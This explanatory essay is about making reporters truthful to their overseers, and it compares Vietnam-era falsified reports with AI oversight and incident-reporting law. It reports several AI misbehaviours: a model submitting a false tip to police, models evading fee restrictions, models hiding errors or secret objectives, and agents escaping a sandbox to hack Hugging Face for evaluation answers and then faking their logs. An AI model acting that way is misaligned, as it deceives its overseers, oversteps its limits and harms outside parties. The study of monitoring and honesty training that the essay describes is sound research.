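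Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published the case on 9 October. The police already had a copy, which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports they then found in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

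Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting would have saved only about nine days. A random audit probably would not have helped much, since a reviewer who read 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had a 1 per cent chance of reading this one. A rule that flagged every form submitted to a government website for human review could have caught it within a day. But someone would have had to think of that rule first, and judging by the instructions, nobody seems to have expected the model to fill in such a form.

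In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic groups the tip with several other cases, such as models working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and judges that they had minimal real-world effect. According to Bot Mutiny, the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

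Anthropic could confirm this by planting known violations among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitoring finds. If the monitoring caught all of 59 planted violations, Anthropic could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of violations of the same kinds. Such a test would have included the false tip only if someone had already thought of it.

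## Making the reporting party more truthful

Even good audits leave most reports unchecked, so an overseer still depends on the reporter's honesty. The overseer can reduce the gain from exaggerating by rewarding accurate reports instead of favourable ones, raise the penalty for exaggerating by law, and protect insiders who disclose what the audits missed.

### Rating officers on candour

During their 1967 fieldwork, Pool and colleagues asked how the Army judged the district advisers who graded the hamlets. Headquarters had given the provinces no standard criteria, so the officials rating the advisers used their own, and some used different ones for different advisers. The researchers feared that as the hamlet grades became more prominent, raters would use them to judge the advisers. They recommended that MACV instruct raters to emphasise "candor and accuracy in reporting rather than progress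 per se".

They also suggested using an asterisk to show Saigon when a grade had changed because the adviser had learned more about a hamlet rather than because the hamlet had changed. Suppose an adviser learns that a hamlet he has always graded B has had a Viet Cong tax collector for a year and is really a D. Without the asterisk, correcting the grade would make the hamlet seem to have gotten much worse on his watch.

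Pool and colleagues wanted senior officers to take the grades more seriously, but warned that lower levels might interpret greater stress as "a call to show progress rather than reality". In 1967 they found definite emphasis on the report in only 4 of the 18 provinces they visited. Advisers may have felt little pressure to inflate the grades partly because hardly anyone above them used the grades. If so, the system needed more attention from senior officers to be useful, but that attention would also have made advisers' reports less honest.

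Rewarding candour is also hard to keep up because the rater has to know who is being candid. Province staff admitted they knew little about what went on in the districts. A rater who knows so little can reward only signs of candour, such as a carefully completed form or an occasional bad grade. An adviser who grades everything low in his first month and then reports a steady recovery will seem both candid and successful. The raters also had superiors who wanted progress, so a rule that applied only to district advisers would have left the province staff with the old incentive. Officers in the War College study were still complaining about efficiency reports in 1970.

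An overseer who eventually learns the truth can reward candour more directly. Suppose an AI agent states a probability p that its work is correct. It loses (1 − p)² points if the work is correct and p² if it is not. If the real chance is 60 per cent, the average loss is

0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p²

which is smallest when p = 0.6. Stating 90 per cent instead raises the average loss from 0.24 to 0.33. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. An agent that correctly predicts certain failure loses nothing, so a bad result costs it no more than a good one. But somebody has to establish whether the work was correct, at least for a random sample, and a manager who also gives the agent points for success brings the old incentive back.

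### Confessions

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a training method called *confessions* that tries to keep those two rewards apart. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and, a quarter of the time, asked it afterwards to report whether it had complied with its policies. Another AI model judged the accuracy of this confession. The confession's reward depended only on that judgement and did not affect the task reward, so a model that had cheated lost no reward by admitting it.

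OpenAI reported that in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the trained model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If, for example, the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, it failed to confess in 22 per cent of those (4.4 ÷ 20).

The training may have added less than this suggests. GPT-5 already confessed fairly readily when asked, and OpenAI's researchers examined confessions from before and after the training and found no deliberate omissions. When the model failed to confess, the cause seemed to be confusion about whether it had done anything wrong. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest.

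The obvious objection is that the overseer still has to grade the confession, and an overseer that could tell whether the model had cheated could have graded the task properly.

OpenAI's reply is that admitting misbehaviour is usually the easiest way to score well on honesty. Checking an admission is also easier than searching for a hidden fault, because the admission tells the judge where to look. Suppose the judge accepts a true confession with probability c and a false denial with probability m. A model that has cheated then scores better by confessing whenever

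c > m

A judge that accepts 80 per cent of false denials and 95 per cent of true confessions still rewards honesty more than lying. If one reward covered both the task and the report, as in the earlier example of a grader that misses a share m of false claims, the penalty would have to be four times the reward for success. The judge must also accept true denials more often than false confessions, or the model will learn to confess to everything.

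The reply seems right for misbehaviour that leaves evidence, such as an edited test. It is weaker if the model can argue convincingly that a doubtful action was within the rules, since m may then exceed c. The method would also fail if developers punished the confessed behaviour. A developer who reads that a model cheated will want to lower its score for the task, but this would teach the model to stop confessing, as Google's accidental penalty taught its model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

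A researcher who posts as abhishuoza partly reproduced the method on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The model had to write five sentences with exact numbers of words and state each count in brackets. The stated counts were wrong in most attempts, but a weak judge tended to believe them. Training made the confessions more truthful, and they stayed truthful when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who rejected failed work. But when the instructions told the model always to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3 per cent of its failures. In models without the training, counting every word before confessing removed most of the false confessions, so many had come from not checking. abhishuoza could not get the model to discover a cheat by itself, so the experiment used false counts that the model already produced before training. It therefore provides little evidence about a model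 that learns to cheat and knows it.

### Training a model to admit a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit serious ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer each one both correctly and incorrectly and, when asked after each answer whether it was true, to reply honestly.

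They then gave the model longer tasks, each with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted one, and when it had none, it falsely admitted one at most 1 per cent of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. It still carried out the secret objectives about as often as before the training.

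In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. Most of the improvement on secret objectives disappeared when they trained the model to call these answers false, which they were, but much of it came back when they trained the model to call them true, as it presumably believed. A judge who grades confessions and penalises a model for not admitting errors it doesn't know about may therefore teach it to guess what the judge thinks.

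To admit its secret objectives, the model only had to repeat what was written in its instructions. It might be unable to describe an objective that it had picked up in training. Some of its apparent honesty may also have been disobedience, because admitting the secret meant breaking an instruction and the training had made the model less obedient in general. It followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that the model also makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training.

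*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to avoid such drawbacks with an honest reporter made of a small set of extra weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Developers switch these weights on only when they want a report, so training the reporter can't change how the model does its work.

### Honesty that varies between training runs

Developers often reward a model only for solving the task and assume that it will stay honest about its failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same small model 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles. The model already admitted many of its failures at the start, and the reward did not depend on whether it continued to. The 20 finished models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 25.7 to 90.3 per cent of their failures.

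Splitting the same calculations into batches of different sizes, which changes only how the computer rounds numbers, was enough to make the rate of admission range from 18.6 to 84.8 per cent. An overseer who found one version of a model candid could not assume the next would be too, even if both scored equally well on benchmarks. The main experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. The variation persisted in two larger models, although their success at the task also varied more.

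The researchers also trained the model to say "Thanks for the question." When the prompt did not indicate when to say it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent between runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated this, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. This supports rewarding honest reports explicitly, as OpenAI did. Feng and colleagues instead discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. Admissions became much more consistent, but the small models solved fewer puzzles.

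The accuracy of a model's report also depends on what the overseer asks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models described their likely behaviour in a situation with what they did in it. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models tended to understate harmful behaviour. The correlation was higher, at 0.16, when models were asked about AI assistants in general. These results are evidence against asking a model before its release whether it would cheat. They do not count directly against confessions, because a confession concerns something the model has just done, with the record in front of it.

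### Insiders in Vietnam

Major Hal Knight and Sergeant Lonnie Franks exposed false records that no audit had found. Franks's letter to a senator about the Lavelle raids quickly led to an Air Force investigation. Knight's letter about Operation Menu corrected the record, but it came more than two years after the campaign had ended.

Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who thought the order of battle greatly undercounted the enemy, had much less effect. In the CBS Reports documentary *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982), over which Westmoreland sued, Adams describes a captured document that put the guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at 50,000, when the official figure was 4,500. He had also noticed that about 250,000 enemy soldiers a year seemed to be dying, being wounded or deserting from a force of 280,000.

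Adams persuaded many of his colleagues, and the CIA argued for higher figures until it gave way in September 1967. He then protested within the agency and complained to its inspector general in 1968. He resigned in 1973 and published his charges in *Harper's* magazine in 1975, after American troops had left Vietnam.

Knight and Franks had made false entries themselves and could identify them, so an investigator could check their claims just by comparing two records. Adams's claim was harder to check because it was an estimate, and other analysts could reasonably dispute how far one province's documents applied to the rest of the country. He also complained to the agency that had agreed to the compromise, while Knight and Franks went to senators whom the Air Force had to answer. Writing to Congress sooner might have helped Adams, but he would still have been asking it to choose between two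 estimates.

### Insiders at AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some employees a safer version of the route Knight and Franks took. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, large developers must run internal channels for concerns and may not retaliate, and an employee whose rights they violate can sue and recover legal fees.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. By analogy, they would fit Adams, whose job was to assess the enemy, better than Franks, who filled in forms. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, so the remaining gap is for employees outside the safety team who see something dangerous but legal.

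Some safety staff have left instead. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February 2026 and that another Anthropic researcher publicly quit in September over AI's risks. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter calling for slower development.

Someone who resigns in protest gives up a job, which makes the warning more credible. But a general warning gives an investigator nothing to check, unlike a list of false coordinates. Someone who leaves also loses access to records that could support a more specific charge later. An employee who stays and reports a particular false statement to the Attorney General is probably more useful to an overseer than one who resigns, though few people can keep both working there and reporting for long.

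### What the law requires companies to report

SB 53 forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most capable models, or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers from misstating their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It is therefore much easier to enforce against falsification than against inflation, because a company that took the most favourable reasonable view of an ambiguous test would have a defence.

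The law's other main duty is to report critical safety incidents to the state. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, gives the deadlines as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with what a company says elsewhere.

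The first big test of the reporting rule came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack with their safety filters off. The models broke out of the isolated evaluation system and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

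A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the harm was not catastrophic. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed by the developer to elicit it. Later that month, METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. The state would still have had to show the materially greater risk.

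The public learned about the hack because both companies disclosed it. A tally of reportable incidents would have left it out, just as MACV's total for enemy strength left out the militias. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked in August for a stronger one.

### Enforcement so far

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 mostly support this. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The Attorney General's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state"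 but did not say it would investigate (Fortune, 2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

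The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. If the case succeeds, it will show that a company can face penalties for misleading assurances about its oversight, but it will provide less evidence about whether SB 53's new reporting duties work.

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. If hiding an incident saved a company $20 million in lost sales, the fine alone would not make hiding it unprofitable, even if the state caught every case. Lawsuits and lost trust may deter a company more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the law with similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

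The European rules have much larger penalties. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A breach like the one at Hugging Face fits this list better than it fits California's definition. The AI Act also lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, which is up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, but it must first know enough about an incident to ask for the information.
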